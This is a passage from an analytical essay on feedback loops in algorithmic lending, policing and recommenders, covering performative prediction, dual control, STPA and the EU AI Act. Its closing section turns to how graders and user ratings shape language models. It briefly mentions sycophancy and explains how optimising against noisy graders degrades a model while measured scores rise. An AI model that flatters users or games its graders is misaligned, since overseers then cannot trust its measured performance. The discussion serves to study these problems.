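The lender must charge 16.7% interest if it expects 10% of borrowers to default, and 23.5% if it expects 15%. Suppose each extra percentage point of interest raises the default rate by s percentage points. Suppose also that 10% of borrowers would default at the lower interest rate, but the lender wrongly expects 15% and charges the higher one.

If s is 0.2, the default rate rises to 11.4%. The lender sees that its forecast was too pessimistic and lowers the interest rate, and 10.4% default in the next round. If s is 0.8, the default rate rises to 15.5%. The lender's forecast now looks slightly too optimistic, so it raises the interest rate again, and 16.1% default in the next round. This runaway continues until the lender reaches a legal limit on interest or stops lending to these people.

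The loop gain is 1.05s / (1 − d)². With a default rate near 10%, errors grow only if s is above 0.77, which would be a very strong response to a one-point rise in the interest rate. With a default rate near 40%, they grow if s is above 0.34, because fewer paying borrowers have to cover the losses on more defaulters. If this loop runs away, it is most likely to do so among people who already pay the highest rates.

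There is good field evidence that lenders set prices by predicted risk, which is the first half of the loop. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 loans made in 2019 through an American platform that approved and priced loans without human involvement. The platform aimed for a higher return on riskier loans. Its annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. These differences suggest that the platform charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

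The platform did not share its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same data to look for the cause. The model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so errors in credit scoring don't always disadvantage the group one might expect. Coots and colleagues could find these errors because the borrowers had received loans and left repayment records. If the platform had refused them, the errors would have stayed hidden. In this respect, a badly priced loan damages the data less than a refusal does.

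The audit did not measure whether higher rates caused defaults, so it can't show whether the loop closes. Some simulations leave out that possibility. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) gives each of its 24,000 simulated people a fixed chance of default between 5% and 25%, whatever the loan costs them.

To measure s, a lender would have to vary interest rates at random. Comparing people who took loans at high and low rates isn't enough, because those who accept a high rate may already be in more financial trouble. The lender could offer everyone the high rate, then lower it for a random half of those who accept. Any difference in defaults would be due to the rate itself.

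### What an auditor can see

A regulator checking a lender for unfairness has only the same incomplete records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these records can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in one group and 30% in another. The regulator can identify such people only by their repayment records, and only approved applicants have those records. The regulator therefore calculates an approval rate of 100% for both groups and finds no gap, whatever the lender does.

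The auditor could use a model to predict what the refused applicants would have done. That produces a usable number, but it is distorted by rejection rates. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of two groups that the lender refuses, and let ε₁ and ε₀ be the average amounts by which the model overestimates repayment among refused people in each group. If the auditor wants to know how much the groups differ in their ability to repay, then

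measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose two groups are equally good at repaying, and the model underestimates the repayment rate of refused people by 20 percentage points in both. If the lender refuses 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the auditor's estimate of the overall repayment rate will be 4 points too low for the first group and 12 points too low for the second. The auditor will therefore measure a gap of 8 points that doesn't exist. This makes the second group look like a worse risk, which would seem to justify the refusals that produced the gap.

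## Which repairs does control theory suggest, and what do they cost?

The right repair for a feedback loop depends on what is wrong with its feedback channel. The table compares the three loops.

| Case | Controller | Action | Feedback | Fault of the channel | Shape of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Police department | Sends patrols to districts | Incidents that officers discover or residents report | Missing where no patrol goes, distorted elsewhere by the number of patrols | Lock-in or slow runaway in models, unconfirmed in working departments |
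| Content recommendation | Platform | Chooses what each user sees | Clicks and viewing time | Distorted by what the platform displayed, missing for items it never showed | Runaway in some models, possible hysteresis on X |
| Credit scoring | Lender | Approves, refuses and prices loans | Repayments and defaults | Missing for refused applicants, delayed for accepted ones | Lock-in of underestimates, possible hysteresis after a default, runaway if high interest causes enough defaults |

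All three controllers fail the observability condition. Their designers could improve the information by adding an independent measurement, reweighting the existing data, or using exploration. They could also leave the information as it is and make the controllers update more slowly or limit their actions.

### When retraining settles down

Organisations often respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this settles down if the model itself is causing the changes. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their procedure, an organisation deploys a model, lets the population respond, fits the best model to the new data, and repeats. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, then

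θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Whether the sequence settles depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. (The distance between two sets of data is how far the average data point must move to turn one set into the other by the most efficient route.)
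- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Perdomo and colleagues prove this by showing that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. εβ/γ is therefore an upper bound on the loop gain, and the condition keeps that bound below 1. The true gain may be lower, so some loops settle even though they don't meet the condition.

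An example from *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) is easy to follow in one variable. The model is a single number θ, the loss is half the squared error, and the data are centred on εθ. Then β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets θ to the average of the new data, which multiplies it by ε each round. The stable point is 0, and a model that starts at 1 moves as follows:

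| Sensitivity ε | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 0 and 1, and it never settles. Hard cutoffs can cause this kind of oscillation in practice, because a tiny change in a score may move a whole patrol or turn an approval into a refusal.

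The condition is also hard to check for a real system, because someone would have to measure ε. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a real credit dataset, but they assumed how applicants would respond. Their theorem assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcomes, but a lender does not.

### A settled loop can still do harm

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be the best one. The same mathematics can describe borrowers. Suppose two equal-sized groups would repay 60% and 40% of the time if predictions had no influence. Suppose also that a group's repayment rate rises 0.3 percentage points for every point the lender's prediction for that group is above 50%, and falls 0.3 points for every point below.

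Retraining settles on predictions of 64.3% and 35.7%. These predictions are exactly right, so the lender has no reason to change them. But even with a loop gain of only 0.3, the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 20/(1 − 0.3), or almost 29, where it levels off.

Minimising the prediction error makes the gap even wider. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25%, and the groups then repay at 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions are too extreme, but the error still falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because they push the groups further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

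*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test with two requirements. Each person's long-run average outcome should not depend on where the system started, and it should be the same for everyone, or at least for everyone who is alike in the respects that may legitimately count. A police department in the urn model fails the first requirement if its districts have equal crime, because the earliest records determine the final split of patrols. The lender above meets the first requirement, because any initial model leads to the same result, but fails the second.

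### An independent measurement

A measurement that does not depend on the controller's decisions can lower the loop gain. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theorem to cases in which only part of the data responds to the model. If a share α does not respond, the bound on the gain falls to

(1 − α)εβ/γ

In the example with ε = 1.2, the loop settles if more than a sixth of the data are independent. If a quarter are, the gain is 0.9, which stops the runaway, but a bias that enters every round would still build up to ten times its size. Residents' crime reports have the same effect in the urn model, where they need substantial weight to bring the patrols close to the right split.

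Such measurements cost money and have biases of their own. Crime reports are less complete in some districts than in others. A lender can look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this leaves out people whom every lender refused. A video site can ask viewers what they were glad to have watched, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Better measurements also don't undo what the loop has already done to people's opinions or credit scores.

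### Reweighting the data

If a department knows how likely it was to patrol each district, it can divide each discovery by that probability. A discovery counts as about 1.1 in a district that gets 90% of patrols and as 10 in a district that gets 10%. This corrects the same distortion as Ensign and colleagues' urn repair, without discarding any records.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose an officer who visited a district every day would discover a crime on 10% of days, or 100 days out of 1,000. If the officer goes there on half of the days, the reweighted estimate averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the officer goes there on 5% of days, there will be only about five discoveries, each counted as 20, and the standard deviation will be about 45. A department that acted on such an estimate immediately could send many patrols to the wrong place by chance.

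Reweighting fails where the probability of a decision is zero. A lender with a fixed cutoff never approves anyone below it, so it has no records of such loans to reweight. Valdrighi and colleagues note that earlier methods for selective labels in changing populations, including one of their own, fail for this reason.

They propose a cautious form of retraining instead. The lender uses real outcomes for accepted applicants. For refused applicants it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. For a linear scoring model, one round of this retraining differs from retraining on complete records by at most

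(R/γ) × average of (refused × width of the limits)

Here R is the maximum size of an applicant's list of features, and "refused" is 1 for refused applicants and 0 for accepted ones. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and knows only that each would repay with a probability between 30% and 80%, the average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Narrowing that range to between 50% and 60% reduces the average to 0.04.

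In a simulated lending market, this method closely matched retraining on complete records. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the model stays within a certain distance of the right stable point, but not that it settles. The lender also needs a trustworthy source for the limits, such as older records of accepted applicants, if people's chances of repaying have not changed much since.

### What a fixed rule hides

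The remaining way to get better information is exploration. Control engineers learned why it is necessary when they tried to work out how a process behaves while a controller was running it, a problem they call closed-loop identification.

Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example with two unknowns. In numbers, suppose that a deviation y changes each round according to

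yₜ₊₁ = Ayₜ + Buₜ

plus some noise, where u is the controller's correction. The true values are A = 1.1 and B = 1, so the deviation grows by 10% a round if nobody corrects it. The controller always applies the correction u = −0.6y, and the deviation therefore halves every round.

The data fit the true values of A and B, but they fit A = 0.5 and B = 0 equally well. With those values, the deviation would halve on its own and the correction would do nothing. Every pair with A − 0.6B = 0.5 fits the data, so collecting more data under the same rule will not narrow the choice. If the controller sometimes applies −0.3y instead, the deviation shrinks only to 80% of its size in those rounds, and only the true values fit both results.

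Similarly, a police department that always responds to recorded crime in the same way can't easily tell whether a drop in crime was caused by extra patrols or would have happened anyway.

Engineers can sometimes identify a process even when the rule is fixed. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which they can do this for a simple linear process without adding an outside signal. For instance, if the correction in the example responded to the previous reading instead of the current one, the data would be enough to tell A from B. But these conditions apply to processes whose output the controller can read on every round, so they do not help a lender that sees no outcome for the people it refuses.

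The dependable solution is to keep varying the action enough to tell the possible explanations apart, which engineers call persistent excitation. Pelckmans describes doing this by adding an outside signal to the controller's input or by switching between rules. Both methods conflict with the controller's ordinary job of keeping deviations small, because learning requires deviations large enough to measure.

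### Controllers that forget

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) discusses bursting, a classic failure of adaptive controllers, which adjust their own rules as they learn. When such a controller is doing well, the process hardly moves, so the readings are mostly noise. The controller keeps updating its estimates from these readings, and the estimates can drift far without making its predictions noticeably worse.

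In the example above, the estimates might drift close to A = 0.5 and B = 0. A controller that avoids wasted effort would then stop making corrections, because it estimates that they have no effect. The deviation then grows by 10% a round. At first it is too small to notice, but after 48 rounds it is about a hundred times as large. The process now swings widely enough for the controller to estimate the true values accurately again. The controller brings the deviation back down, and its estimates start to drift again.

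During a calm period, a learning controller's predictions are accurate and the process is steady, so recent good performance is poor evidence that the controller still has a correct model of the process.

### What is a trial worth?

In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum formulated the conflict between acting and learning mathematically, under the name dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that an adaptive controller bases its actions only on past observations, whereas a dual controller also accounts for what it could learn from future ones.

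The lender that had wrongly stopped lending to a group shows the difference. It earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the group's true repayment rate is 85% and a 70% chance that it is 70%. The average loan would earn 0.25 units in the first case and lose 0.5 in the second. A trial of 100 random loans would therefore lose 27.5 units on average, so a lender that considers only the trial's own profit or loss will not run it.

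But 100 loans would nearly always show which rate is correct. If it is 85%, the lender can earn 0.25 units from each later applicant. The chance of this is 30%, so the trial is worth 0.075 units per later applicant. The trial pays for itself if the lender expects at least 367 later applicants.

If the lender expects only 200, refusing the whole group is most profitable, even though the error may then last forever. Dual control finds the best trade-off for the controller's own goal, and the lender's goal leaves out what good borrowers lose when they are refused. Lenders will therefore probably run fewer trials than would be best for everyone.

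Real problems are much harder to solve. Wittenmark (2002) writes in *Adaptive dual control* that the optimal solution is computationally intractable, so engineers use approximations, many of which start with a cautious controller and add some probing. Lecture slides from Lund University add that an action can change what the controller will be able to learn later. For example, a borrower who defaults on a trial loan may never apply again.

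In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) found an explicit solution for a restricted class of linear systems with one input. The controller adds a random element to its actions while it has too little data, and stops once it has enough. Rantzer assumes the controller already knows how the process behaves on its own and needs to learn only the effect of its actions, because that is the part it can't learn without acting. The solution also assumes the process stays the same. A lender whose applicants change from year to year would have to keep exploring.

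### Who pays for exploration?

Exploration in a recommender can strengthen the loop it was meant to correct. In Jiang and colleagues' model, small random errors sped up the growth of interests because they led the recommender to items the user could come to like even more. Exploration improves a controller's estimates of the process it controls, and a platform that aims only for engagement will use those estimates to increase engagement.

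Random trials in policing and lending can harm particular people. A random patrol sends officers to a place that the records gave no reason to patrol, where they may stop people or arrest them for minor offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. To measure the effect of patrols, a department also has to leave some high-risk places unpatrolled, and residents there lose protection if patrols work. If a lender approves 100 random applicants and 15 default, each of the 15 loses 150 points from their credit score in Liu and colleagues' model. The trial benefits the lender and later applicants.

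A lender can make a trial cheaper by approving only people just below its cutoff, but it then learns nothing about people far below the cutoff, whom it may be rejecting because its estimate is badly wrong. Smaller trial loans also limit losses, although someone who repays a small loan might not manage a large one.

Exploration is sometimes unethical. *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) describes NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of opioid overdose for American doctors and pharmacists. A patient who gets too little pain relief may try other doctors and pharmacies. This can raise the score, and the next doctor may then prescribe even less. No clinic could ethically prescribe opioids at random to study this loop. Biswas and colleagues suggest simulating such systems before deployment and monitoring them continuously afterwards.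 Monitoring can detect a rise in the number of people refused treatment, but it can't show how those patients would have done with it.

### Slower updates

An organisation can also move its model only part of the way towards the newly trained one. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a version of this as a cheaper way to compute updates. In the one-variable example, moving a fraction η of the way gives

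θₜ₊₁ = [1 − η(1 − ε)]θₜ

The table shows the factor by which each round multiplies a deviation. A negative sensitivity means the data move opposite to the prediction, as when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy.

| Sensitivity ε | Full retraining | Moving a tenth of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

Slower updating stabilizes the last case, in which full retraining overshoots by more each time. But when ε is 1.2, the deviation still grows without limit, though it doubles every 35 rounds instead of every four. Predictive policing is mostly a loop of this second kind, so slower updates would delay a runaway without preventing it. As in Google's quota incident, the extra time helps only if somebody is watching the system.

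A model that updates slowly is also slow to correct ordinary mistakes. When ε is 0.5, full retraining halves an error in one round, while the slower version takes about 14 rounds. If crime really moves to another district, patrols will follow it late.

### A limit on the action

The simplest repair is to forbid extreme actions. For example, a police department could cap each district at 60% of patrols. In the urn model with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the higher-crime district's share would then stop at 60% instead of reaching 100%, but its correct share is about 52%. The cap doesn't fix the feedback, so patrols would stay at the limit. Whoever sets the limit in effect decides the allocation, and the limit will be wrong if one district really has 70% of the crime.

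A minimum can be more useful than a maximum. If every district gets at least 5% of patrols, the department keeps getting some data from all of them, and the probabilities needed for reweighting are never zero. A minimum is therefore a modest form of exploration, with the same drawbacks for the people it affects.

Limits can also change people's outcomes. Zhou and colleagues imagine a lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and gives no more credit to anyone who defaults. People on low incomes are more likely to default on such a large loan. If the limit were three times a person's salary, more low-income borrowers might repay and build up a credit history. But the lender would then offer poorer people smaller loans, which is unequal treatment. Zhou and colleagues use the example to show that equal treatment in one round of lending can conflict with equal results over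 many rounds.

### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to deal with feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that outputs which may be biased will affect the system's later inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. An earlier draft, which Zhou and colleagues quote, required only that developers address the loops.

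The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses.

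Many existing systems will have more time to comply or will be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model indefinitely, unless routine retraining counts as a significant design change, which is unclear from the amendment. The law enforcement uses in Annex III mostly concern assessments of individuals, so software that forecasts crime by place may not be covered. Video and news recommenders are generally not listed in Annex III.

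Article 15(4) also does not define an adequate mitigation measure. It sets no limit on the loop gain and does not require anyone to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, meaning a change in the data after a model is trained. The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. A developer that did only this might believe it had complied, but in all three cases retraining on the system's own data is part of the loop.

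## Is it a control failure when people disagree about the goal?

A controller needs a goal before anyone can say that it has failed. Everyone agreed that the Mars Polar Lander should land intact, but people disagree about what police patrols, news feeds and lending decisions should achieve. An analyst who calls a feedback loop in one of these systems a control failure has already picked a goal, and someone with a different goal can reply that the system is working.

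### The goal in the urn model

Ensign and colleagues explicitly set the goal that a region with a given percentage of a precinct's crime should get the same percentage of the precinct's police. They defend this goal in one footnote, arguing that if there are exactly enough officers to stop all crime, sending them out in proportion to crime will stop all of it.

The footnote's argument works only when there are exactly enough officers to stop every crime. Suppose district A has 60 crimes, district B has 40, and each officer can stop one. With 100 officers, only a 60–40 split stops every crime. With 50 officers, the department stops 50 crimes whether it sends 30 to A and 20 to B or all 50 to A. Someone could still prefer the first split because it stops half the crime in each district, but that is a fairness argument, which is not in the footnote.

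A proportional split may not even stop the most crime. Suppose district A has 80 crimes and district B has 20, and each officer in a district has a 50% chance of stopping any given crime there. Ten officers split 8 to 2 stop 94.7 crimes on average. A 6 to 4 split stops 97.5, because the seventh and eighth officers in A stop few additional crimes. The model also only counts crimes, so a murder weighs the same as drug possession. Someone who thinks the police should leave drug users alone would not count possession at all.

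Ensign and colleagues also define predictive policing as allocating officers to detect crime. If the goal is to detect as much crime as possible, the runaway in their model is a success. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, 1,000 days of patrols in B alone discover 110 crimes on average, compared with about 105 if the patrols are split in proportion to the crime rates. The runaway is a failure only if the goal is something other than maximizing discoveries.

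The objection is right that whether the system has failed depends on the goal, but it has less force against the diagnosis that feedback is missing. A department that wants the most discoveries and one that wants proportional patrols both need to know how much crime each district has. If every patrol is in B and crime in A rises to 20%, neither department will find out from its patrols, so the missing feedback is a fault under both goals. It matters less to someone who wants fewer police stops everywhere, who may even worry that better data would make the police more active.

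### When engagement is the target

A platform that aims for engagement and gets it has not had a control failure. A critic who says the platform harms its users is judging it by a different goal.

This disagreement is easy to confuse with a simpler problem, in which an organisation chooses a poor proxy for a goal that everyone shares. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, gives an example from an STPA analysis of the risk scores that many American states use to monitor prescriptions. The stated goal was to reduce opioid addiction and overdoses, but the scores were built to minimise drug diversion (the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs). Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, but overdose deaths rose. These national trends don't prove that the scores caused any deaths, because much else changed in the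 same years, but they give the states reason to doubt the proxy, judged by their own goal.

Harm from engagement algorithms can be a control failure or a disagreement about the goal, depending on what the company's goal is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company's researchers had found significant effects of Instagram's engagement algorithms on teenage girls' mental health, and that the company systematically ignored the findings. If Meta's goal includes its users' health, this is ignored feedback, as with the O-ring data before the *Challenger* launch. If its only goal is engagement, the findings don't measure how well it is meeting that goal.

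There could still be a control failure one level up, because a regulator with a duty to protect children is also a controller, and the platform is part of the process it controls. The claim that "the recommender is out of control" is incomplete unless the critic says who was supposed to control it and for what purpose.

Accuracy also can't settle a dispute about goals. The lender's feedback loop was stable and its predictions were correct, but those predictions widened the gap between two groups, which many people would call unjust. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance, which can do more harm as its classifications become more accurate.

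### Putting the disagreement on the list

STPA gives safety engineers a partial answer because it begins by listing the losses to prevent. Leveson and Thomas allow the list to include any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, from a death to a leak of private data. Analysts ask users, producers, customers and operators what they value, and translate each value into a loss. They can rank the losses, and they should record any that they deliberately leave out.

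People who disagree can therefore each add their concern to the list of losses. For police patrols, one entry might be that residents suffer crime, and another that officers stop residents without good reason. Preventing them may take different numbers of officers, but preventing either requires better information about districts where patrols rarely go. The department could start collecting that information before anyone settles the dispute.

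The same disagreement comes up again when analysts rank the losses, or when somebody decides whose losses to include. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. Someone the police stop on the street is not a customer and may have little influence over management or regulations.

The history of car safety shows why it matters which harms are on the list. According to Kroll and colleagues, the American car industry once treated safety as a matter of road design, driver education and traffic enforcement, none of which was the manufacturers' responsibility. In 1965, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued for counting harm to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which the people in a car hit its interior. An engineer who left the second collision off the list would have had little reason to fit a seat belt.

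### STPA for contested harms

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for harms that people disagree about. The adapted method, PHASE, adds sociotechnical losses to the usual losses of life, money and performance. The paper tests it on three systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sociotechnical losses included patients' privacy for the sepsis model, and creativity and diversity for the image generators.

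PHASE also allows a component to change roles. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling them. A diagram that showed the software only as an adviser would omit this control.

Rismani and colleagues claim that making the list of losses an explicit first step lets other people see what is missing and object, not that their method makes analysts think of every harm. This is plausible, but it helps only if those people get to see the list. One researcher carried out the analyses, with advice from experts and review by the co-authors. The team accepts that the analyst's values affect the result, and suggests having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

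de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought in more people. They studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that the city uses, and one of its entries, a program called Avola. Avola applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. Eight people took part in the study, from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations, and six of them helped to map the system.

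Civil society staff added ways to complain that the register had left out, and city staff added the political bodies that approve such systems. The researchers used the combined map for a full STPA and found hazards that the register alone did not reveal. For example, the register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but not what the assessment had found. The document itself said that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Complaints went to the caseworker handling the case, so if Avola made the same mistake about many people, the city might treat each complaint separately and never notice the pattern.

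This is a useful result about missing feedback, although the hazards are possible scenarios, not observed harms. It is weaker evidence that STPA can handle a disputed goal. The participants worked on the map and the researchers did the rest of the analysis, so the study doesn't show what would happen if one group cared most about wrongful refusals and another about wrongful payments. The study also included no benefit claimants.

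### Equal impact as a goal

Another reply is to propose a goal that people on different sides might accept. Zhou and colleagues take theirs from American civil rights law, which is concerned with both equal treatment and equal impact. Equal treatment applies to one pass through the loop. Equal impact, their test for the long run, requires everyone's average outcome to approach the same level from any starting point. If yᵢ(j) is the outcome for person i in round j, this means that

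[yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)] / (k + 1) → r as k grows

with the same r for every person i.

To find out when the starting point stops mattering, Zhou and colleagues model people as moving at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the system's output. One can draw each state as a point and each possible move as an arrow. Their result has two parts:

- If the arrows give a route from every state to every other, the graph is strongly connected and the system has an invariant measure. This is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after another round.
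- If there is also some fixed number of moves that can take a person from any state to any state, the graph's adjacency matrix is primitive. The invariant measure is then unique, and the system approaches it from any starting point.

For linear systems, the proof also relies on the stability of the controller and of the filter that summarises people's behaviour for it.

A simple lending example shows what these conditions achieve. Suppose that each year, 10% of people with access to credit lose it and 20% of those without it regain it. In the long run, each person has access 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 67%, of the time, whether or not they started with it. If people in a second group lose access at 20% a year and regain it at the same 20% rate, they have it only 50% of the time. Both groups meet the conditions, but the impact is unequal because the conditions remove the influence of the past without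 removing the differences between people.

The lender could equalise the outcomes by readmitting 40% of the second group each year, but then it would be treating the groups differently. New Haven faced this conflict over a promotion test for firefighters, in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2009. Everyone had taken the same test, but pass rates differed by race, and the city declined to use the results.

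A system can also achieve equal impact by making everyone worse off. If the lender never readmitted anybody, everyone would eventually lose access, and the long-run averages would all be zero. The definition also needs to require that the shared outcome be good.

Integral control, a common engineering method, can make the goal harder to reach. It adjusts an action according to the accumulated past error, which helps to keep a total on target. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can make individuals' long-run outcomes depend on the starting point. This can go unnoticed if only the total is checked, since a lender could make exactly 50 loans a year to 100 applicants by always choosing the same 50 people.

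Zhou and colleagues tested their idea in a simulated mortgage market using American income data for 2002 to 2020. Over five runs with 1,000 households each, average default rates fell to a similar level for Black, white and Asian households. They did not prove that the rates would become equal, and they used an assumed formula for repayment behaviour. They chose default rates as the outcome, but groups could have equal default rates while one got far fewer mortgages. People who agreed on equal impact could therefore still disagree about what to equalise.

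### Does safety engineering narrow social harms?

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI systems, but ask whether the language of safety engineering would limit the "rich, thick view" of social harm that activists, researchers and policymakers want. An analysis is valid only within the boundaries its analysts set, and it replaces things that matter with proxies. They warn that as an analysis becomes more detailed, people will more easily mistake passing it for being safe.

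The Dutch study somewhat supports this worry. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, and one of them remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. The staff wanted to know how a decision had affected someone. An entry such as "denial of benefits" is the same for a family that has to borrow for a week and one that loses its home.

Kroll and colleagues would use STAMP anyway, mainly because it brings managers and regulators into the same analysis as the software. Engineers in other fields have also used it to find hazards in advance and recommend changes. One objection is that extra controls make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in answering that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against that model. Redesigning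 the system to remove a hazard is even better because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

They treat it as an open question whether these benefits carry over to AI. The three applications described here are encouraging, but they were carried out by people who favour the method. Kroll co-wrote the prescription study, and Roel Dobbe co-wrote the other two. None of the three compared STPA with having a similar group discuss possible harms for the same amount of time. For now, the best case for STPA is probably that it finds missing feedback and unclear responsibilities. Interviewing the people affected would be a better way to learn how serious a harm is.

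### Two meanings of control

STAMP and mathematical control theory both use feedback loops, but for different purposes. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, and they interpret control broadly enough to include insurance, courts and workplace culture. An analyst can search a control diagram and discover that nobody receives a warning, but can't use the diagram to prove that an error will die out. Control theory makes that proof possible only for a particular set of equations, and someone has to justify using those equations for a real police department or lender.

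In the three cases, mathematics did most of the work of explaining the loops, and much of it came from outside control theory:

| Case | What explained the loop | What someone must justify | What STAMP can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | A theorem about urns, from probability theory | That officers discover and residents report crime at the true rates | Who should notice a district that gets no patrols |
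| Content recommendation | Models of changing interests and opinions, several of them from control theory | How strongly people return to their original views | Who is responsible for harms that engagement doesn't measure |
| Credit scoring | Statistics of missing data, and proofs about repeated retraining | How loans change borrowers and their scores | What a regulator can see beyond the lender's own records |

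STAMP was most useful in Google's quota incident, where the engineers needed to know why nobody had stopped a pending cut and could not have learned this from an equation. It could similarly help with the oversight of predictive policing. PredPol's maker did not give its customers the Indianapolis study. A control diagram would show that the police departments had no channel for receiving it, which a stability theorem would leave out.

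## How do user ratings and automated graders shape the AI models they are meant to check?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Because OpenAI has stated its goal, it is easier to judge whether the company has lost control of a model than whether a social network has lost control of its feed. In control terms, the developer of a language model is the controller, the model is the controlled process, and training is the action. The feedback comes from user ratings, automated graders and tests.

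Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a set of tests that checks whether code works, or a second model that predicts what people would like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several such scores, including ones for whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. The weight given to each score affects how the trained model behaves.

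Developers use a grader's scores both to measure how good a model is and to change it. Using the scores to change the model makes them a less reliable measure of how good it is.

### How optimising for a score changes what it means

Random error in a test is enough to cause this problem. Suppose that in each round a developer tests ten small changes to a model and keeps the best one if it appears to beat the current version. Every change really lowers the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but the measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Any one change will look like an improvement 31% of the time, but at least one of the ten will do so more than 97% of the time. After 100 rounds the model will have lost almost 10 points, although the developer measured a gain every time it accepted a change.

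*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The decline is faster if the developer tries more changes per round and slower if the test is longer. In the example, a test with 16 times as many questions would cut the random error to a quarter and the loss to about 2 points.

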